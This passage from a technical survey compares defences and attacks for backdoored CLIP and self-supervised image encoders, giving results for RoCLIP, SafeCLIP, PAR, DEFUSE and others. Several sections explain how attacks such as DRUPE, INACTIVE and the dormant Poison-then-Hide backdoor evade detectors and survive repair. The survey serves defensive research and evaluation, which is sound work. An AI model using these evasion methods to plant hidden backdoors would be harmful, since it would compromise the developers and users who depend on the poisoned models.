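The poisoned models had an accuracy of 59–60%, so cleaning them with synthetic data lowered it by about ten points. Caption retrieval hardly got worse, perhaps because the synthetic captions describe their images more accurately than web captions do.

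Singh and colleagues tested one attack designed to defeat PAR. They poisoned a cleaned model a second time to see whether PAR would then return it to its original backdoored weights, but PAR removed the striped-overlay backdoor again. They did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to survive large changes in the embeddings. Because they poisoned their models using the ordinary CLIP loss, it is also not known whether PAR avoids the problem that Verma and colleagues found in CleanCLIP.

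*CleanerCLIP* (2024) fine-tunes on counterfactual captions that alter the original meaning in finer detail, but Singh and colleagues could not compare it with PAR because CleanerCLIP's code was not available. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Antidote* that fine-tuning the whole model gives little protection against the newest attacks and lowers accuracy when clean data is scarce. They tune a prompt for each class instead. This should need less data, but it limits the repair to a chosen list of classes, whereas CleanCLIP and PAR produce a general-purpose model.

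### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

A trainer who suspects the data is poisoned can try to prevent the model from learning to link poisoned images with their captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) builds on a difference in learning speed. Clean pairs about the same subject push the model in similar directions, so images of dogs soon move close to captions about dogs. Poisoned pairs lack this reinforcement, so their images and captions move together more slowly at first.

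RoCLIP uses this early period. It keeps a pool of caption embeddings about 2% the size of the dataset. Every third epoch, it pulls each image towards the nearest caption in the pool instead of the image's own caption. After each batch, the batch's captions replace the oldest ones in the pool. The other epochs use the ordinary CLIP loss, and RoCLIP augments images and captions in every epoch.

For a clean dog photo, the nearest caption in the pool will probably be about another dog. A poisoned dog photo will probably get a dog caption too, because the encoder has not yet learned to connect the trigger with bananas. The false caption therefore loses its influence in these epochs, and the dog caption pulls the triggered image back towards its real subject. If the encoder had already learned the connection, the nearest caption could be about bananas, and training on it would strengthen the backdoor.

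Yang and colleagues trained on 1 million image-text pairs, 150 of them with a patch. RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 78% to zero. They also tested targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger and aims to change the model's prediction for one image. The attack worked on 15 of 16 images without a defence and on two with RoCLIP.

A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs separates the pool from the altered images and captions:

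| Training | ASR, patch | Success of targeted poisoning | Accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Altered images and captions only | 0.3% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0.7% | 0% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The alterations alone almost eliminate this backdoor and give the best classifier. The pool mainly helps against targeted poisoning, and it lowers accuracy somewhat. RoCLIP also stopped a clean-label attack in another test, probably more because of the alterations than the pool. The triggered images in that attack really show the target, so a caption from the pool would support the link between the trigger and the target.

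This protection may not hold with longer training and more poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues also used altered images and captions during pre-training, as part of their combined loss, and the patch attack still had an ASR of 90.7%. They trained for 64 epochs with 1,500 poisoned pairs, compared with 24 epochs and 150 pairs in RoCLIP's main test. Yang and colleagues note that longer training makes a model easier to poison.

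Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP to fine-tune an already trained CLIP on poisoned data. The ASR was 1.5% for the noise overlay but 75.1% for the noise patch and 82.0% for the striped patch, and accuracy fell to 47–48%. They poisoned 0.5% of the data, more than 30 times the rate in the original test, and RoCLIP was not meant for fine-tuning, so the results are better evidence of its limits than of its value in pre-training.

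### SafeCLIP: separating safe pairs from risky ones

RoCLIP changes the captions of clean and poisoned images alike, which wastes many correct captions. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) introduces a successor, SafeCLIP, that keeps correct captions where it can. SafeCLIP first trains the two encoders separately, with image-only and text-only contrastive losses, so that false captions have no effect. It then briefly applies the CLIP loss, measures the similarity of each image to its caption, and puts the pairs with high similarity in a safe set and the rest in a risky set.

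SafeCLIP then trains the model on the safe pairs with the CLIP loss. It uses the images and captions of the risky pairs only in the separate losses, which never pull a risky image towards its caption. As training continues, SafeCLIP moves more pairs into the safe set.

The split assumes that a false pair looks like a poor match before the model has learned the trigger. In a clean-label attack, however, the captions fit the images, so many of the attack's pairs could enter the safe set. Like density filtering, the split can also misjudge unusual clean pairs, but SafeCLIP keeps using them.

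*Better Safe than Sorry* reports that SafeCLIP has an attack success rate of nearly zero for both backdoors and targeted poisoning, with accuracy close to ordinary CLIP's. RoCLIP did worse in the same comparison. On one dataset, the success rate of targeted poisoning was 37.5 points higher against RoCLIP than against SafeCLIP, and RoCLIP lost nearly 10% in both zero-shot and linear classification. This contradicts the RoCLIP paper's claim that RoCLIP has about the same zero-shot accuracy as CLIP and improves linear classification. In the RoCLIP paper's own results, however, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also drops, from 9.6% to 6.6%.

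Singh and colleagues also tried SafeCLIP in fine-tuning and got an accuracy of 39% with an ASR of 41% for the striped overlay. They describe the adaptation as difficult because SafeCLIP relies on starting with untrained encoders. Their test shows that the method does not transfer easily to trained models, but it does not challenge the method's results in pre-training.

### Clean data, computing cost and accuracy

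Methods that act before a link forms need no clean data, while methods that repair a finished model need a large amount of it. The accuracy figures in this table are zero-shot results on ImageNet. The models differ greatly in quality, so only the change within a row is informative.

| Method | When it applies | Clean pairs used | Cost | Accuracy without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
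| RoCLIP | Pre-training | None | About 6% more time and memory | 9.6% and 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP | Pre-training | None | Separate losses and repeated splitting of the data | About equal |
| CleanCLIP | After training | 250,000 | 1.5 times ordinary training per step | 57.6% and 53.0% |
| PAR | After training | 250,000, real or synthetic | 1.5 times ordinary training per step | 57.6% and 53.0% |

(CleanCLIP and PAR have the same accuracy because Singh and colleagues chose PAR's threshold to match CleanCLIP on the striped patch, which this table uses.)

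Repair takes more computation per step than pre-training but far less in total. Ten epochs on 250,000 pairs, at 1.5 times the usual computation per step, are equivalent to one ordinary pass over 3.75 million pairs. That is less than 1% of a single pass over the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used. RoCLIP's relative overhead is small, but RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both work during pre-training, so if a finished model is found to have a backdoor, using either one means training again from scratch.

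Finding 250,000 clean pairs may be harder than running the computation. Someone who could reliably pick them out of a poisoned collection would already have a good detector. Singh and colleagues report that PAR tolerates a little remaining poison, and that using synthetic pairs avoids the problem but lowers accuracy more.

A trainer can also try to prevent the backdoor and then fine-tune the resulting model. Singh and colleagues provide partial evidence for this. They trained a model from scratch on poisoned images from the SafeCLIP project, without SafeCLIP's protection, and PAR reduced its ASR from 91.3% to zero while accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. A backdoor that got past SafeCLIP itself might be harder to remove, because SafeCLIP uses image-only and text-only losses in pre-training, and Verma and colleagues found that CleanCLIP is less effective on models trained with such losses.

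## Attacks that imitate clean embeddings, and how the defences compare

Simple attacks leave signs in the embeddings, such as collapse onto one point, unusual density or a mismatch with the image. Several recent attacks avoid some of these signs, and their results against existing defences show which signs an attacker can remove.

### Spreading the triggered embeddings out

*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues) measured two differences between triggered and clean embeddings in an encoder attacked with BadEncoder. The triggered embeddings lay outside the clean distribution, at a distance of 0.1073, while two random sets of clean embeddings were only 0.0075 apart. They were also tightly packed, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for clean images.

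AdvEmbed, an older attack that Tao and colleagues adapted to encoders, removes only one of the two signs of a backdoor. It makes triggered embeddings resemble clean ones but does not spread them out. DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes embeddings cluster together, still detected it.

Tao and colleagues' own attack, DRUPE, moves the triggered embeddings inside the clean distribution and spreads them over the area that the target class occupies. They report that, compared with existing attacks, DRUPE reduces the distance to the clean distribution by a factor of ten and the similarity among triggered images by a factor of three, with about the same attack success rate and clean accuracy. Applied to the BadEncoder figures, these factors would give a distance of about 0.011 and a similarity of 0.33, both close to the clean values. In their tests, DRUPE evaded DECREE and Beatrix,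 which had detected triggered inputs from earlier attacks with more than 90% accuracy.

A small test suggests that DRUPE is also hard to detect by inspecting a downstream classifier instead of the encoder. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports results for MMBD, a detector for backdoored classifiers, on five traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. MMBD examined each classifier five times and detected the backdoor in one of the 25 runs (4%). An improved version detected it in 60%.

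### What a successful attack cannot match

The ASR limits how closely triggered embeddings can follow clean ones. Suppose that a task has ten equally common classes, so an accurate classifier assigns about 10% of clean images to the target class. If the ASR is 97%, the same classifier assigns 97% of triggered images to it. The classifier's only input is the embedding, so the two distributions of embeddings must have a total variation distance of at least

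$$0.97 - 0.10 = 0.87$$

on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). DRUPE can therefore make triggered embeddings look like clean embeddings of the target class, but not like a random sample of all clean embeddings. The small distance that Tao and colleagues report does not contradict this. They use a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the embeddings would have to move, so it can be small even when two distributions barely overlap.

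A defender can see this difference only in a large group of triggered inputs, because each triggered embedding on its own looks like an ordinary truck's. If one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, the share of apparent trucks rises from 10% to 10.09%, which is too small a change to notice.

The mismatch between an image and its embedding is detectable in single inputs. DRUPE changes where a triggered image of a dog lands within the truck region, but the image still gets a truck's embedding. This probably explains why DeDe and the Platonic defence, which both look for such a mismatch, detected DRUPE so well in their designers' tests. An attacker might reduce the mismatch, but couldn't remove it completely without disabling the attack.

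### Faint and optimised triggers

Other attacks change the trigger. INACTIVE, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, uses one that people can hardly see. Many faint triggers fail on contrastive encoders because they resemble the cropping and recolouring that training teaches the encoder to ignore. The paper proves this for the extreme case in which an encoder gives every altered copy of an image exactly the same embedding. If the trigger is one of these alterations, the triggered image keeps its original embedding and there is no backdoor.

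Real encoders only approximate this, but the effect is large. When the attacker controlled training and used a slight warp as the trigger, ASR averaged 10.9% over six combinations of training data and downstream task. INACTIVE's trigger is equally faint but differs from the usual alterations, and its ASR averaged 99.1%. Encoders backdoored with INACTIVE averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, compared with 73.0% for clean encoders.

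INACTIVE removes the compact trigger that DECREE searches for and also reduces the difference between triggered and clean embeddings. On a CIFAR-10 encoder, Beatrix detected 499 of 500 triggered images from BadEncoder but none of 500 from INACTIVE. On an STL10 encoder, it detected 458 from BadEncoder and 5 from INACTIVE.

The result for DECREE is less clear. It flags encoders that score below 0.1, and it flagged none of the six INACTIVE encoders, which scored from 0.15 to 0.39. But on the scale that Feng and colleagues used for DECREE, even a mask over the whole image scores only 0.33, so the test seems to have used a different scale. If its scores are shares of the whole image, they have to be divided by three to match the original scale. Four of the six encoders would then score below 0.1, and DECREE would have flagged them.

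The paper also reports that ASSET, which trains a detector using trusted images, found only 7.1% of the poisoned samples. The stated poisoning rate was 100%, but it is unclear what that is a percentage of. ASSET assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned, so if the rate refers to the whole training set, the test is weak evidence of how well the method works.

None of these three detectors compares an embedding with the content of its image. INACTIVE still gives triggered images embeddings close to those of target-class images, so the mismatch between embedding and content should remain.

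BadCLIP, the attack on CLIP's image encoder, uses optimised noise as its trigger. Chen and colleagues compared detectors when they introduced DEFUSE, and their results suggest that BadCLIP's triggered embeddings stand out less from clean ones than those of an ordinary patch attack on CLIP.

### Four detectors on seven attacks

DEFUSE generates an image from the embedding and checks whether it shows the same subject as the input. Chen and colleagues compared it with DECREE, DeDe and density detection, which scores an image by how isolated its embedding is. Their attacks included BLTO, a poisoning attack on image-only encoders with an optimised trigger. The table gives the AUPRC of each detector:

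| Attack | DECREE | Density detection | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Patch backdoor in CLIP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The weakest detectors had a precision of about 50%, which implies that around half of the test images carried a trigger and that random guessing would score about 0.5. Density detection, which Huang and colleagues designed for the patch backdoor in CLIP, is excellent on that attack but no better than chance on SSLBKD, CTRL and BLTO. This fits the evidence that poisoned embeddings are isolated in CLIP but mix with clean ones in image-only encoders. However, the CTRL test used a CLIP encoder, so the type of attack matters too. DEFUSE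 is best or joint best in every row.

Density detection scores 0.79 on DRUPE, almost as high as DEFUSE and higher than it scores on BadEncoder. This does not fit a simple account in which DRUPE defeats density tests and leaves only the mismatch to detect. Density detection possibly does worse on BadEncoder because the triggered embeddings are so close together that each has many near neighbours and does not look isolated. Spreading them out, as DRUPE does, makes DECREE's search harder but could make each embedding look more isolated. DRUPE also probably matched the clean distribution imperfectly in this encoder.

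Chen and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and it puts the older detectors at a disadvantage. DECREE was designed to judge a whole encoder, not individual images, so its AUPRCs of 0.48 on BadEncoder and 0.47 on DRUPE do not show that it would miss encoders backdoored by these attacks. In the test by Feng and colleagues, it flagged all 297 BadEncoder encoders.

DeDe was built for 64×64-pixel images, but this test used 224×224. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results to the higher resolution, which makes its reconstructions and pixel distances less reliable. A second version of DeDe, with a decoder trained on different data, did no better overall, scoring between 0.51 and 0.71. The test shows that DeDe does not work at this resolution without changes, which matters because CLIP takes images of this size.

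Density detection had to handle far more triggered images than it was designed for. DEFUSE had an advantage because its decoder was trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on other ImageNet photographs.

The comparison also leaves out the poisoning attack introduced in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), although most of DEFUSE's designers worked on that attack. According to that paper, both supervised and self-supervised detectors struggle to find it. The Platonic defence detected it well in CLIP, so a mismatch probably exists, but that does not show how well DEFUSE would detect it.

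DEFUSE leads the comparison but still flags too many clean images to be ready for use on every input. With an even mix of clean and triggered images, its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of clean images for the patch backdoor in CLIP and 23% for CTRL. For DRUPE, it found 80% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged about 14% of the clean ones. If triggers were rare, most flagged images would be clean, as with DeDe.

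### The same detectors as data filters

Chen and colleagues also tested the detectors on training data with 1% poisoned samples, which is closer to what density detection expects. Each filter could remove at most 10% of the data, so random removal would find about 10% of the poisoned samples. PatchSearch, which looks for patches that move other images into a new cluster, took part with and without its final classifier:

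| Filter | SSLBKD | BadEncoder | Patch backdoor in CLIP | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density detection | 8.5% | 13.6% | 93.8% | 19.5% |
| DeDe | 12.2% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| PatchSearch, no classifier | 23.1% | 27.9% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| PatchSearch with classifier | 98.3% | 99.9% | 26.9% | 17.8% |

Density detection again worked only on the patch backdoor in CLIP, where it reduced the ASR from 95.2% to 2.1%. The high share of triggered images in the first test is therefore not the only reason it failed on the other attacks.

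PatchSearch shows almost the opposite pattern. With its classifier, it finds nearly all the poisoned samples in the image-only encoders but few in CLIP, even though CLIP's patch backdoor uses the kind of trigger it looks for. The classifier learns from the most suspicious patches, but in CLIP it probably had few real triggers to learn from, because the first stage found hardly more poisoned samples than random removal would. Like DEFUSE's version, it needed 10,000 clean images.

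Small differences in ASR after filtering are weak evidence of how well a defence works. Density detection removed 8.5% of SSLBKD's poisoned samples, slightly less than random removal would, yet the ASR rose from 51.2% to 70.9% after retraining. The poisoning rate barely changed, so most of the increase presumably comes from variation between training runs.

### A backdoor that waits for fine-tuning

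All these attacks work as soon as the attacker releases the encoder. The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) instead stays dormant until a developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The attacker does not control the fine-tuning but must know roughly what the developer will use the encoder for and have some similar labelled images.

In the main test, the developer fine-tunes an ImageNet encoder to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, and the target class is "parking lot". The ASR rose from 0.01% at release to 87.1% after fine-tuning for a ResNet-50, and from 6.1% to 60.4% for a CLIP image encoder. The fine-tuned encoders were 92.9% and 95.1% accurate, respectively, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

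The attack also worked when the developer's aerial photographs came from a different collection. It almost never worked in another test, where the attacker prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. The ASR was 10.4%, but the classifier assigned 10.3% of the same images to the target digit without the trigger, mostly because they showed that digit. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate of 0.04%, which counts only images of other classes that the trigger moves to the target.

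Unlike the other attacks, Poison-then-Hide implants the backdoor with a classification loss on labelled images. The attacker does not try to place triggered embeddings at a chosen point or to match a distribution. Tests against it show how well embedding-level defences work against a backdoor they were not designed for, but are weaker evidence about contrastive attacks.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) plants a backdoor that is active from the start and is meant to survive later fine-tuning on clean data. It claims a nearly perfect ASR against nineteen defences with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Such claims depend on how well the attackers set up the defences, as the conflicting results for CleanCLIP against the original BadCLIP show.

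### Existing defences against the dormant backdoor

Jin and colleagues ran DECREE on ten attacked ResNet-50 models, five before fine-tuning and five after, and it flagged none. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, so it violates DECREE's assumption of a compact trigger. The retest was also stricter than the original because Jin and colleagues divide the mask's size by the number of pixels, so the threshold of 0.1 means 10% of the image instead of about 30%. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the ten models, but this may have been a false alarm because the true target was not among its five most suspicious classes.

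The retest of MIMIC, which repairs an encoder by distillation, measured the ASR again after more fine-tuning on clean data. The reference encoder was either truly clean or a pruned one that might not be:

| Encoder under repair | Reference encoder | ASR after MIMIC | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Clean | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Dormant | Pruned | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| Already fine-tuned | Clean | 0.3% | 6.7% |
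| Already fine-tuned | Pruned | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The ASR was below 4% after every repair but rose again in all four cases. For the dormant encoders, the low ASR after MIMIC is not an improvement, because it was already 0.01% before the repair. Only the last column shows whether the repair worked. Even the 47.5% (±25 points) in that column is well below the 87.1% without a repair, so MIMIC seems to weaken the backdoor without removing it.

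Jin and colleagues use the reference encoder as the teacher and, apparently, the suspect encoder as the student. In the original method of Han and colleagues, the suspect encoder teaches a student with random starting weights. The original might do better, because a student that starts from the backdoored weights could easily keep part of the backdoor.

Pruning gave a similar result. Removing the least active channels from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 reduced the ASR to 20.1% and accuracy to 61.7%. Further training on clean data brought accuracy back to 92.4% but also raised the ASR to 47.6%. MARTINI, which reconstructs triggers and retrains the model on the correct labels, left an ASR of 81.5% after clean fine-tuning.

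DeDe appears to help at first. It reduced the ASR from 87.1% to 17.7% for the ResNet-50 and from 53.4% to 7.0% for CLIP, but only by rejecting most of the inputs:

| Encoder | Clean images rejected | ASR after filtering | ASR among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 17.7% | 95.6% |
| CLIP | 88.9% | 7.0% | 66.0% |

DeDe accepted about 18.5% of triggered images for the ResNet-50 and 10.6% for CLIP (the third column divided by the fourth). It therefore rejected about 81% and 89% of them, almost the same as for clean images, so random rejection at these rates would have worked about as well.

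This is the most negative of several independent tests of DeDe. DeDe was also less accurate in the tests of BackdoorIDS and the Platonic defence than its designers had reported. The later tests differ from the original ones in image size, data and attacks, so they do not refute the original results, but they suggest that DeDe needs careful adjustment to each new setting.

CLIP-Inspector, which searches for a faint trigger instead of a compact one, was the only clear success. It flagged all five CLIP models. After the repair, accuracy was 95.1% and the ASR was 2.15%. With 45 classes, about 2.2% of images would belong to the target class anyway, so we would expect this ASR from a model without a backdoor.

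Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for prompt-tuned CLIP, so Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to encoders whose weights had all changed. Their CLIP encoder had also been trained further on ImageNet labels before the attack. The result suggests that the method is more general than its original use. However, Jin and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the encoder further after this repair, and that step brought the backdoor back after MIMIC. The adapted version flagged all five attacked models, but this does not show how often it would flag clean ones.

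### When a mismatch becomes visible

CLIP-Inspector succeeded after fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active. Finding a dormant backdoor in a newly released encoder is a different problem, because the trigger may barely change the embeddings at that stage. If so, the embeddings will still match their images, and checking them with a decoder or against a set of reference encoders will reveal nothing wrong. The backdoor would lie in how the weights respond to later training, and comparing current embeddings cannot measure that.

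Poison-then-Hide may leave its backdoor detectable in the embeddings. Its concealment stage lowers the target class's score on triggered images, but does not directly require an image and its triggered copy to have similar embeddings. The trigger could still move the embedding in a direction that has no effect on the released classifier but affects a later one. The ASR of 0.01% at release does not rule this out, because the ResNet-50's accuracy on aerial photographs was only 2.1% then, about chance. Measuring the similarity between images and their triggered copies, at release and after fine-tuning, would show whether the backdoor is already detectable at release.

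Until then, a developer who fine-tunes an encoder has good reason to check both the download and the fine-tuned version, and to check again after a repair or further training. A detector such as DEFUSE would need a new decoder each time, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings. Detection may also become harder. After fine-tuning on aerial photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.6% to 29.0%, which suggests that its embeddings had lost much of their information about other subjects. A decoder would then have trouble reconstructing many clean images too. The CLIP encoder changed much less, with an ImageNet accuracy of 85.2% after fine-tuning, so a mismatch between an image and its reconstruction might be easier to recognise.

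A dormant backdoor can become active even when the developer changes few weights. In one test with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, the developer trained only 2.5% of the parameters and the attack success rate still reached 55.0%. Freezing the whole encoder would leave its embeddings unchanged, but a new classifier could still pick up any shift that the trigger already causes in them.
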